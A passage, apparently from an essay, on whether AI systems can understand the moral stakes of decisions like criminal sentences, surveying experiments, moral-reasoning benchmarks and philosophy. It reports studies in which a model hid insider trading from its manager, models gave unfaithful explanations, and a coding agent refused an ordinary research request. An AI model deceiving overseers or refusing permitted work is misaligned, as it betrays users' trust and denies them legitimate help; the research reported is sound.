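| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

People disliked the machine's decision to operate even when the child recovered, so they were not just reacting to bad results. But one success doesn't establish that the machine decides as well as the doctor. Participants could still have thought that it had been lucky, or that it would do worse with the next child.

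Bigman and Gray suspected that people object to machines because machines seem to lack a full mind. They asked participants how well each decider could think and plan, and how much it could feel things like pain and fear. The parole computer scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, while the human parole board scored 3.88 and 3.70. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for much of the gap in how acceptable participants found human and machine deciders, although in the case of the child who recovered, only the thinking ratings had a clear effect.

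That fits the idea that people want a decider who understands, but it is a correlation. People who already disliked the machine might have given its mind a low score for that reason. A better test is to change how much the machine seems to feel. Bigman and Gray played participants a recording of the hospital computer, which either said in a flat voice that it had no emotions or said in an expressive voice that it did. The expressive version raised the computer's score for feeling from 1.14 to 1.95 but hardly changed how acceptable participants found it. Perhaps feeling matters less than the correlation suggests, or perhaps, as Bigman and Gray propose, a computer that claims to have emotions is unnerving. The increase may also have been too small to make a difference, since 1.95 is still a very low score.

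Expertise had a large effect, but only when people compared the two deciders directly. When the doctor and the computer both succeeded in 75% of cases, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded in 95% of cases and the doctor in 75%, 72% chose it. The first result shows little about how strongly people preferred the doctor, because even a slight preference would settle the choice when success rates are equal. The second is more informative because it shows that most people preferred an extra twenty percentage points of accuracy to whatever the doctor offered, though a little over a quarter did not. When participants rated only one decider, however, a 95% success rate did not make the computer more acceptable. A ministry choosing between judges and a program is like the participants who compared two deciders, while a defendant who meets only the program is more like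 those who rated one.

Another hundred people could also choose a doctor who took the computer's advice. Sixty-four of them did, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and four wanted the computer to decide.

### Robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, asked 1,710 Americans about a man who loses his case before either a human or an algorithm. Depending on the version, he was denied a refund for a smudged camera, denied bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter after a bank teller had a fatal heart attack during his robbery. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail case, the gap was 0.58 points.

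The understanding requirement applies only to grave decisions. If the public held it, people should mind an algorithm much more when it imposes a fifteen-year sentence than when it refuses a refund. The estimated gap was 0.56 points for the sentence and 0.35 for the refund, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance.

The researchers also varied the procedure. In some versions Smith had a hearing, which with the algorithm meant speaking to a computer that transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. In some, anyone could understand how the decision was made. In the bail experiment, each of these features raised fairness ratings by about 0.3 points, so participants rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither.

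Hearings also raised the ratings of human judges, so offering one does not necessarily close the gap between them and algorithms. In both experiments, the hearing helped the human somewhat more than the algorithm, although neither difference was statistically significant. Giving reasons may do more to close the gap. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 Germans decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. Reasons specific to the case improved ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, and sometimes the gap effectively disappeared.

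Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tried to explain the gap in the bail case. Their analysis attributed 29% of it to beliefs about accuracy, 27% to beliefs about whether the decider had considered all the relevant facts, 12% to beliefs about whether it understood Smith's perspective, and 2% to whether he seemed to have had a say. People therefore seem to care much more about careful and correct decisions than about understanding, but the 12% may be too low. Someone who thinks that an algorithm can't understand Smith may for that reason doubt that it considered everything relevant, and then part of the 27% is due to beliefs about understanding. The analysis also needs strong assumptions that nobody can check. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the text described both deciders as highly accurate, so telling people that two deciders are equally good does not make them believe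 it.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with 7,651 participants, added a human judge who consulted an algorithm but had the final say. The fairness gap disappeared, even when the judge gave the case only minimal scrutiny. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people viewed joint decisions by a human and an AI much as they viewed purely human ones.

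A judge who barely looks at the file has little chance to understand what jail would mean for the defendant. If people wanted the judge to understand this, a brief review should have reassured them less than a thorough one, but it did not. The simpler explanation is that they wanted a person to be in charge, though they may have assumed that any human judge understands jail well enough at a glance. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a token human makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. The public might even have accepted the reviews by Cigna doctors, who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal.

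### The same words from a different author

Label experiments come closer to matched deciders. Everyone reads the same words, and only the stated author differs.

Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine such studies with 6,282 people. Participants described an emotional situation of their own and received an AI-written reply. Those who believed a person had written it found it more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading it. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care, rather than ones that showed an understanding of the situation. So people seem fairly willing to accept that a machine knows what is wrong, but they discount its claim to feel or care. "Understanding the stakes" can mean either of these.

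*AI can help people feel heard* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that AI-written messages made recipients feel more heard than human-written ones did, until the recipients learned where the messages came from.

Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis and colleagues (2024) gave people identical advice and attributed it to a human, an AI, or both together. People found the advice more empathic when it was attributed to a human than to an AI, but they also found it more reliable. Both effects were small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. A patient who prefers advice labeled as human may therefore simply want correct advice.

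Advice from a human and an AI together scored no better than advice from the AI alone, whereas adding a human judge had closed the gap in court. Perhaps people care whether the human visibly has the last word. Even that may not be enough for doctors. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 1,276 adults rated a doctor who, in some versions, used AI. When the doctor used it only for administration, her empathy rating fell from 4.00 to 3.80, and people were less willing to make an appointment. A doctor who lets a program handle her paperwork understands her patients no less than before, so a real lack of understanding can't explain this reaction.

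Not every study finds a penalty for the AI label. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In the first of two experiments, with 641 participants, GPT-4's advice was rated higher in quality than the human advice, whatever its label. Calling it AI-written lowered its average rating from 4.13 to 3.91 out of 5, but the label's overall effect was not statistically significant. Unlike in Rubin and colleagues' studies, these participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. People may care more about who is speaking when the trouble is their own, which would fit the view that understanding is owed to the person affected.

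Still, a message of support differs from a criminal sentence, because much of its value comes from somebody caring enough to write it, and few defendants expect that of a judge. The participants who felt better because they thought a person had written to them were also mistaken, since the author was an AI. They were helped by the belief that someone understood, and a dishonest court could produce that belief without anybody understanding anything.

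### When people trust the machine more

Some people worry instead that a human decider will have ulterior motives. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when an AI checks whether a company follows moral rules that others have set, such as a ban on forced labour. In one study, people rated a bank 5.24 out of 7 when its compliance officer was an AI and 4.21 when the officer was human. They suspected the human of more ulterior motives.

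The set-up favoured the AI, because participants read that the bank paid its executives according to its profits, which gave the human an obvious reason to cheat. The researchers' explanation also failed one test. They expected the AI's advantage to disappear when they told some participants that the officer, human or AI, had previously put money before ethics. This lowered both scores, but the AI still scored about 0.3 points higher.

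A further study with 302 Americans compared checking compliance with rules to deciding what the rules should be. Participants used a slider to rate who would act more ethically, from 0 (a human) to 100 (an AI). The average was 46.9 for checking compliance and 34.5 for making the rules, so the AI did not score above the human in either role. Answers varied very widely in both groups. When asked to explain their ratings, 52% of the rule-making group said that moral questions need a human, and 18% cited the AI's lack of selfish motives. In the compliance group, the figures were 33% and 35%.

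Sentencing involves both enforcing rules and, to some extent, making them. People might not mind a machine applying a ten-year statutory minimum, which is somebody else's rule, but a judge who decides how much it matters that a getaway driver didn't know about the gun is closer to making a rule.

Expectations about human deciders also differ between groups. In the follow-up to the robot court experiments, adding a human judge closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals, perhaps because a judge's involvement is less reassuring to people who trust judges less. Henning and Langenbach also cite studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. These results suggest that Susienka was right to allow that people who have suffered biased treatment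 might reasonably want an AI judge.

### What the ratings are evidence of

The experiments show that many people, not just philosophers, prefer human deciders, at least in the few countries studied. This gives courts a practical reason for caution. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research suggesting that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, so people might obey a court less if it adopted an algorithm, even a more accurate one. This reason holds even if the public is wrong about algorithms. But it would disappear if people got used to them, whereas the understanding requirement is supposed to hold whatever people are used to.

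These experiments don't show that the preference is correct. If patients thought the same advice less reliable under a woman's name, that wouldn't mean women give worse advice. A defender of the preference can fairly say that moral argument has to start from what seems wrong to people. But then it matters exactly what seems wrong to them, and it could be several things other than a lack of understanding.

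Expected error is the best-supported explanation, since both the court and the medical experiments found it. People may also expect machines to have different values. In four studies, Myers and Everett's *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* found that people expect such advisers to be more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of several, and that they distrust advisers who are more willing to do so. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* attributes to Longoni and colleagues the proposal that patients think an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about them. All three are worries about getting the wrong decision, and none applies to matched deciders. People may also dislike machines because they are unfamiliar, or because nobody seems accountable for what they do.

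### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies compare a human who presumably understands with a machine that presumably doesn't, so we can't tell from them whether people object to the machine or to the lack of understanding. They also need a comparison with a *human* who doesn't understand. Suppose a court gives a clerk the getaway driver's file in code. She applies a table correctly and writes down "10", without knowing that the case is about a crime or that the number means years in prison. The court has to be responsible for her ignorance, because participants would otherwise blame her for not bothering to find out.

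Researchers could then compare her with a judge who has read the file and thought about what ten years would do to the driver, and with a program that applies the same table. All three would impose the same sentence. To make that believable, participants would first see the three agree on a long run of cases and then predict what each would do in the next few. Anyone who predicted different sentences would still be worrying about results, and the researchers could measure how much of the difference in people's reactions to the three came from that worry. They would also vary whether a named official must answer for the sentence, and whether the courts adopted the procedure last month or twenty years ago.

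Suppose participants rated the judge 5.0 out of 7 for fairness and the program 4.4. If they rated the clerk 4.9, her lack of understanding would explain only about 0.1 of the 0.6-point gap, and people would mostly be objecting to the program because it is a machine. If they rated her 4.5, lack of understanding would explain nearly all of the gap. If her rating was low but rose once an official answered for her sentences, that would suggest people had mainly wanted someone to hold responsible.

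Ratings out of 7 are a poor measure of what people would give up, so the researchers should also ask participants how many extra days in prison they would accept to have the judge instead of the clerk. The answers would give a rough estimate of *w*, the weight of the wrong a prisoner suffers when the decider doesn't understand. It would be worth asking people awaiting sentence too, since they would know better than most how bad an extra day in prison is.

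## Tests of whether AI systems grasp moral stakes

The clerk in that imagined experiment doesn't understand the driver's sentence, because the researchers have hidden its meaning from her. Establishing what an AI system understands is much harder. A language model has learned from many descriptions of prison, and if asked what ten years there would do to the driver, it may answer better than the judge would. People have argued for decades about whether good answers are evidence of understanding.

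### What good answers can show

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the rulebook, copies out the shapes it prescribes, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, but he has no idea what the questions or answers mean. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

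One common reply is that the man is only part of the system, and the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about this. If Searle is right, a system like the room could be the matched decider that lacks understanding, and no written exam would reveal the difference.

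An exam could still show that a system *doesn't* understand. If a program sentences a driver to four years when the file calls him "the defendant" and nine when it calls him "the accused", it isn't following the reasons in the case, whatever one thinks of Searle's Chinese room argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a later thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that predicts failures an exam could detect. A very intelligent octopus eavesdrops on two stranded people, learns to predict their messages, and impersonates one of them. It manages ordinary conversation, but fails when a good answer depends on connecting words to things it has never observed.

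In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Julia Haas and colleagues (2026) distinguish *moral performance*, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from *moral competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them right. Kant's self-interested shopkeeper shows moral performance without moral competence. Haas and colleagues raise a practical worry they call the "facsimile problem": a model may reach a good answer by reasoning about the case or by reproducing something in its training data, and the two can look the same.

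Better tests could remove much of this worry, though no test would satisfy Searle. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, the researchers propose using problems that no model has met before, such as a case of artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. They also propose varying the details, including some that matter morally and some that don't. For example, a lie to a spouse is easier to excuse if it protects a surprise party, but whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference.

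Most existing tests are cruder. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain that these tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts match people's judgments about carefully chosen cases. Both matched deciders would get the same score on such a test.

### Marking the reasoning instead of the verdict

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to mark how models reason about 1,000 dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down a friend's unappetising meal. In others, the AI system must act, for instance as a research agent that could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 marking criteria for each dilemma and weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Another language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

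Suppose the getaway driver's case were scored on only three criteria: pointing out that he didn't know about the gun (+3), considering what the shopkeeper went through (+2), and advising his lawyer to hide evidence (−3). An answer that included the first and left out the other two would earn three points for pointing out his ignorance and three for not advising the lawyer to hide evidence, which is six of the eight available points, or 75%.

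Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the working notes that 14 models produced before answering, or to summaries of those notes where companies kept the originals private. On average, the notes met 81% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, 53% of those for identifying relevant considerations, and 48% of those for weighing them.

Experts did not come close to full marks either. When they tried to write good answers to 30 of the dilemmas, one group averaged 0.53 out of 1, and another group, arguing for the opposite conclusions, averaged 0.55. The similar averages suggest that the criteria don't favour one verdict over the other, which is what a test of reasoning needs.

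Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought that the benchmark had underrated the models, because an essay on a dilemma always leaves something out, and omitting a point doesn't show that the writer was unaware of it. So they had three leading models write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done. On 100 dilemmas, the models' criteria covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' criteria. The same models' open-ended answers had scored 68% to 72%.

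The models also raised many points that the philosophers had not. Zhu and Lazar compared lists from 11 models with the philosophers' lists on 100 dilemmas, chosen because the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 that appeared only in a philosopher's. Much of what only the models raised was advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions, and Zhu and Lazar accept that some of it may not count as moral considerations.

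Of the points found only in the philosophers' lists, 152 concerned effects on somebody's career, finances or reputation, compared with 85 of those found only in the models' lists. For respect for dignity, the counts were 4 and 50. The philosophers more often added a concrete consequence for someone in the case, while the models more often added a general value. These categories are small parts of both totals, though, and a language model sorted the points.

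Zhu and Lazar also criticized the philosophers' criteria. Under MoReBench's own rules, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, but 44% of the criteria were too specific. After language models rewrote those, average scores rose from 71% to 89%. The criticism is fair, but broader criteria are also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose from 70% to 89%, so the revised test barely separates it from the best models available to Zhu and Lazar.

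### Grasp or recall

Small models did surprisingly well at writing criteria too. Four of them covered 81% to 86% of the philosophers' content, although their open-ended answers scored only 54% to 58%. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, covered more than Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Mistral 7B can't have memorised the philosophers' criteria, which appeared two years after it did. But it could easily have learned from older texts that people who discuss medical dilemmas usually mention consent, risk and the family's wishes. A list of these would cover a good part of any expert's criteria, even if its writer didn't understand how consent bears on this particular patient. To see how much of the score comes from general points like these, researchers could measure how well criteria written for a *different* medical dilemma cover the philosophers' list. If they covered 70%, a score of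 86% would be much less impressive.

Recognising moral considerations may be easy. Children learn early that lying and hurting people matter, and small models may learn this from text just as readily. If so, writing criteria tests something that nearly everybody can do, and success at it is weak evidence of the harder ability to decide what conclusion the considerations support. Zhu and Lazar distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer, and say that their results don't settle whether models judge for the right reasons.

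Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) object in *Position* that MoReBench can reward a model for listing considerations without integrating them. The same problem is familiar in courts, where a judge may write that she has "taken into account" the driver's age, his ignorance of the gun and the harm to the shopkeeper when none of them affected her decision.

Dilemmas written for a test also tend to leave out irrelevant details. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests for highlighting the morally relevant features in advance, and for not checking whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A real case file contains irrelevant details such as bus tickets and old addresses, and somebody has to see that the one line about what the driver's friends told him matters more.

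### Changing the mood, the wording and the stakes

If a model gives a verdict because of the relevant considerations, changing anything else should not change the verdict, but it often does. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in cases that were not very ambiguous. Haas and colleagues describe models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

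Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, varied wording and stakes separately. In one of their three scenarios, a technical-support agent has to decide whether to recommend a pricier plan to a confused elderly customer who has already refused one as too expensive. The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario that differed only in wording, and set five levels of seriousness, which in this scenario ranged from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on each of nine models.

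For eight of the nine models, rewording alone changed how often the model took a given action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The stakes had a more sensible effect on recommendations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the more expensive plan 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing extra and 2% of the time when it would take half the customer's pension. Libert and colleagues also report that models rarely wavered back and forth as the stakes rose, with marked wavering in only five of 27 combinations of model and scenario. But a model that ignored the stakes would not waver either, and two of the nine models hardly changed their recommendations however much the plan cost.

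A model can respond both to the harm a decision will do to someone and to irrelevant wording. Irrelevant details influence people too, as when a commander's remorse influenced the federal judges in the war crimes experiment. Libert and colleagues didn't test people on their scenarios, so their figures don't show that models are more easily swayed by such details than judges are.

If a model recommends different prison sentences when the same case file is reworded, it might have a settled policy that the variations in wording obscure, or it might have no policy at all. In the first case, a court could compensate by running each file in twenty wordings and taking the average sentence. In the second, the average would not represent anything the model had judged, and on Hills's account an agent must *judge* that ten years is too harsh before it can understand why.

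### Whether the stated reasons do any work

A model's explanation for an answer can sound plausible but have little to do with how the model reached that answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, showed models multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models then leaned towards (A) on the next question and gave plausible reasons that hardly ever mentioned the pattern. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) treats such results as a reason for caution about any test that relies on a model's written reasoning.

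Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for the same gap in moral cases. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Other language models then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment up to universal principles. They placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, which Kasat and colleagues say only about a fifth of people reach.

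The models' reasons generally matched their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match). But some models regularly gave lofty reasons for actions that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral judgment without the judgment itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

I doubt that the mismatch shows this. Kohlberg's stages classify people's reasons, and the same choice can appear at any stage. One man might steal the drug because life matters more than property, and another because his wife's family will be furious if he doesn't. It is hard to see how a marker could identify the stage from the theft alone. The markers were also language models, trained to talk about ethics in much the same way as the models they were marking.

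A more revealing test would change the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. Suppose a model's sentence for the getaway driver is four years, and the stated reason is that he didn't know about the gun. Researchers could then submit two altered versions of the file, one in which he knew about the gun and one in which he was rude in court. If the sentence rises to nine years in the first version and stays at four in the second, his ignorance affected the sentence as the explanation claimed. If his rudeness adds five years and his knowledge adds none, the explanation is false.

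### Signs of moral concepts inside models

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it processes a case. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 14 models that anyone can inspect, using about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A model's state after reading a scenario is a long list of numbers. The average list for the care scenarios minus the average list for the other scenarios gives a "direction" for care, and the same method works for the other four concerns.

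The team then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Posts about care tended to score higher along the care direction than other posts. The same pattern held for all five concerns, even in the seven models that had only been trained to predict text. But in the weakest cases, a post with the right label may have outscored one without it little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

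The team then added or subtracted some of the care direction in a model's internal state while the model answered a moral questionnaire. The model's ratings for care rose and fell accordingly. The same method worked in 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern.

These results are evidence against the simplest version of the worry that AI systems only imitate moral understanding, which is that they match each question to a stored answer. If a model did only that, we would not expect cases as different as a neglected patient and a beaten dog to share an internal signal, or changes to that signal to shift the model's answers so predictably. Searle would still object that the signal is just another symbol the machine doesn't understand.

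Freire and colleagues caution more specifically that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it robustly or appropriately. The interference does show that the models use these signals somehow, but filling in a questionnaire about care is very different from sentencing someone. A model with a signal for care may detect that somebody is suffering without giving that suffering the right weight against everything else in the case file.

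### What models do when nobody has posed a dilemma

Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes the ability to recognise and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them, and notes that either can exist without the other. Lazar thinks current models probably reason about morality better than the median human, but says this research has mostly concerned the ability. To test the disposition, researchers can give a model a job and see what it does when breaking a rule would help.

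Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn devised a test of this kind in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. A model acts as a stock trader and receives an insider tip about a lucrative trade, but nobody asks it whether using the tip would be wrong. In the original experiment, GPT-4 traded on the tip although it knew that management disapproved of insider trading, and then hid the real reason from its manager. It seems to have recognized that the trade was forbidden without letting that stop it.

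Libert and colleagues ran this scenario on seven newer models, 300 times at each of eleven settings of *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks words. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B did not break the rule at any setting. Mistral Small 3.2 broke it in 59% to 76% of runs. DeepSeek V3.1 broke it in 5% of runs at the lowest temperature and 53% at a higher one.

The three models that refused behaved as one would hope if the wrongness of the trade guided them, but they may just have learned to avoid anything that looks like insider trading, a well-known crime. DeepSeek's results are harder to explain by moral reasons, because a higher temperature adds randomness, which has no bearing on whether the trade is wrong. At most, it revealed how weakly the model was committed to refusing.

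Rewording the insider-trading scenario could also shift a model's rate of lawbreaking by almost 89 percentage points. Libert and colleagues cite other research in which models were more inclined to do dangerous things, such as synthesising chemical weapons, when their software tools had more harmless-sounding names. A charitable explanation is that the names misled the models about what the tools would do. Not knowing the consequences would be different from being indifferent to them, but it would still be a serious defect in anything that makes decisions about people.

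Models can also follow rules too readily. Lazar reports that training models to obey the rules that apply to them also leads them to try to make users comply with rules, even absurd or unjust ones. While preparing a paper on this, Lazar wanted to find people who had asked on internet forums how to get around such rules. OpenAI's coding agent Codex refused outright to help. Anthropic's Claude was reluctant but explained why, and was reassured once Lazar addressed its concerns.

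Claude's response is better evidence of being guided by reasons because it changed when the reasons did, though this is one person's account of one exchange. The difference matters for a court because a model's obedience would look like moral understanding until the model had to apply an unjust rule. A model that never breaks a rule would pass the insider-trading test, but it would also impose a ten-year statutory minimum on the getaway driver without registering that anything was wrong.

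### Which of Hills's abilities the tests reach

Hills's six abilities are a stricter standard than any of these tests. The table compares the evidence with each ability, using the examples of the driver and the woman who kept her brother's bag.

| Ability | Closest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Following an explanation of why ten years is too harsh | Some models change course when new information settles a dilemma, and others don't | Doubtful |
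| Explaining it in one's own words | Models give detailed moral explanations, which may not match what produced the verdict | Shown for giving explanations, doubtful for giving the true ones |
| Reaching the verdict from the reason | Rewording a case can reverse the verdict while every reason stays the same | Doubtful |
| Reaching the verdict about the woman from the similar reason | Models that are steady in one scenario are often unsteady in another | Doubtful |
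| Supplying the reason when given the verdict | Models can list many considerations, including the right ones | Untested |
| Supplying the reason in the woman's case | None | Untested |

The evidence on whether AI systems follow explanations comes from another part of Libert and colleagues' study, which added information that left only one sensible choice. In a scenario about a financial service, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing details of a data policy after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online instead. GPT-5.4 adjusted perfectly in the same scenario, although its choices had been erratic before it got the new information. This is indirect evidence at best, because following an explanation involves more than taking in a new fact.

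Models seem worse at the verdict abilities than their long lists of considerations might suggest. A reworded case is the easiest kind of similar case, because the reasons are identical. A model that fails on one can't be relied on to see what the driver and the woman with the bag have in common. Newer models may be more consistent, and a model that wavers over a finely balanced choice might still give consistent verdicts about a plainly unjust sentence.

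The researchers in these studies didn't ask a model to supply the reason for a verdict. Zhu and Lazar's task doesn't test this either, because a model that lists thirty considerations, including the driver's ignorance of the gun, hasn't picked out his ignorance as the explanation. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the whole file, telling it only that an appeal court found ten years too harsh, and allowing it to name one reason. The file should contain tempting wrong answers, such as the driver's good manners and respectable parents. Researchers could then repeat the test with the woman's file.

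## Whether grasping the stakes requires feeling or vulnerability

If a future model passes all of these tests, it will understand, by Hills's standard, why ten years is too harsh. Many people would still deny that it grasps what is at stake, because it has never been bored, lonely or afraid.

### Zombies, colours and moral emotions

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that has no experiences, so it might cry at a sad film without feeling anything. A *moral zombie* would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise to them without empathy or guilt. Véliz accepts that we can imagine such creatures doing good and harm, just as hurricanes do harm. But she thinks it is incoherent to regard them as moral agents, because nobody can understand what it means to hurt someone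 without knowing what pain is like.

For Véliz, the only experience a decision-maker needs is a general sense of pleasure and pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. People use that general sense when they imagine the effects of an action. They flinch at some effects and warm to others, and these reactions move them to act or hold back. Following Hume, Véliz holds that belief alone never moves anyone to act morally. For an AI that feels nothing, values would be "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight. On this view, a sentencing program could give the right weight to the years a prisoner would lose with his daughter and still not value them.

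Some of her supporting claims now look dated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, but Claude became willing to help Lazar after Lazar addressed its concerns, which at least looks like persuasion. This doesn't undermine her main argument, since a zombie would by definition respond to persuasion just as a person does. She also worries that calling algorithms moral agents will let the people who build and use them escape blame. That is a good reason to be careful with the label, but it isn't evidence about what a machine can understand.

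In 2016, Raffaele Rodogno made a narrower argument about the concept of wrongness. As Semler presents it, nobody can use that concept correctly without a firm grasp of when certain emotions are appropriate. In Rodogno's comparison with the concept of red, a blind woman has a device that identifies the frequency of light from whatever she touches. She can make most inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she can't understand why some colours seem calm or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. A being without moral emotions would similarly miss part of what "wrong" means.

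### A life behind the words

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and focuses less on pain than on the life of the person who makes a moral claim. Sparrow imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his father's organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, follows its advice, and sleeps soundly.

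Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would mind if Adam used an app to calculate his mortgage payments, because anyone's arithmetic would do as well as his. But the decision about his father belongs to him, and so will any remorse. Other people's advice may help him, but how much depends on who they are. A woman who once had to make the same decision may help Adam with a sentence that would be banal on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that machines can't stand behind their words as she can, because they have no lives that could show they know what they are talking about, and no faces or bodies that would let us tell sincerity from pretence.

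This explains well why an app is a poor adviser, but its implications for courts are less clear. A judge isn't advising the driver, and she may impose a just sentence whatever life she has led. If authority depended on experience, a former prisoner would have more right to speak about ten years in prison than nearly any judge.

Remorse is more relevant. Sparrow finds it hard to imagine guilt blighting a machine's life, and concludes that a machine's decisions can never be decisions *for it*. A judge who finds out that she imprisoned an innocent man may feel remorse for years, and this is part of what Susienka means by bearing the weight of a sentence. But remorse comes after the decision, so it may be good evidence that the judge understood what she was doing without being part of that understanding.

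### Reckoning and judgment

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith instead focused on AI's lack of *judgment*, which he described as dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment. In an abstract for *Reckoning and Judgment*, a 2019 University of Copenhagen talk, he distinguished it from *reckoning*, the kind of calculation at which computers excel. He expected reckoning systems to change the world, but saw nothing in AI that approached judgment.

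Keer (2022), in *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again*, quotes an example Smith used to show what he thought computers lack. Someone tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in a slot, and just beforehand a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. Smith objects that the computer cannot distinguish that particular stick from *whatever is in the slot*.

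A court could make the same mistake if a clerk attached another man's file to the driver's case. A judge who discovered this would be appalled, because she meant to sentence the man in front of her, not whoever the file describes. Smith would say that a reckoning system has only the file. Researchers could partly test this by telling a system halfway through a case that the defendant's fingerprints don't match the file and seeing whether it stops.

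Smith also thought that the difference between right and wrong had to matter to the system itself, which is harder to test. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, Mitchell (2026) quotes Smith's verdict on most computer systems: "They don't give a damn." Hauser notes in a review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase comes from the philosopher John Haugeland. Mitchell agrees that today's chatbots have no self for which anything is at stake.

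Smith's requirement is closer to caring than to feeling, because he asks for commitment to the world and not any particular sensation. But it is not entirely clear how much he means by "judgment". Keer finds it hard to tell when Smith is describing a definite mechanism and when he means judgment in the everyday sense, which includes wisdom and even virtue. The driver needs both from a judge, since she can be quite sure that she has the right man in front of her and still be unwise about what to do with him. Hauser wishes that Smith had discussed what happens when people lack judgment. Anyone who wants to use Smith's distinction to keep machines out of court faces the same question, since some human judges seem to lack judgment too.

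### Semler's reply

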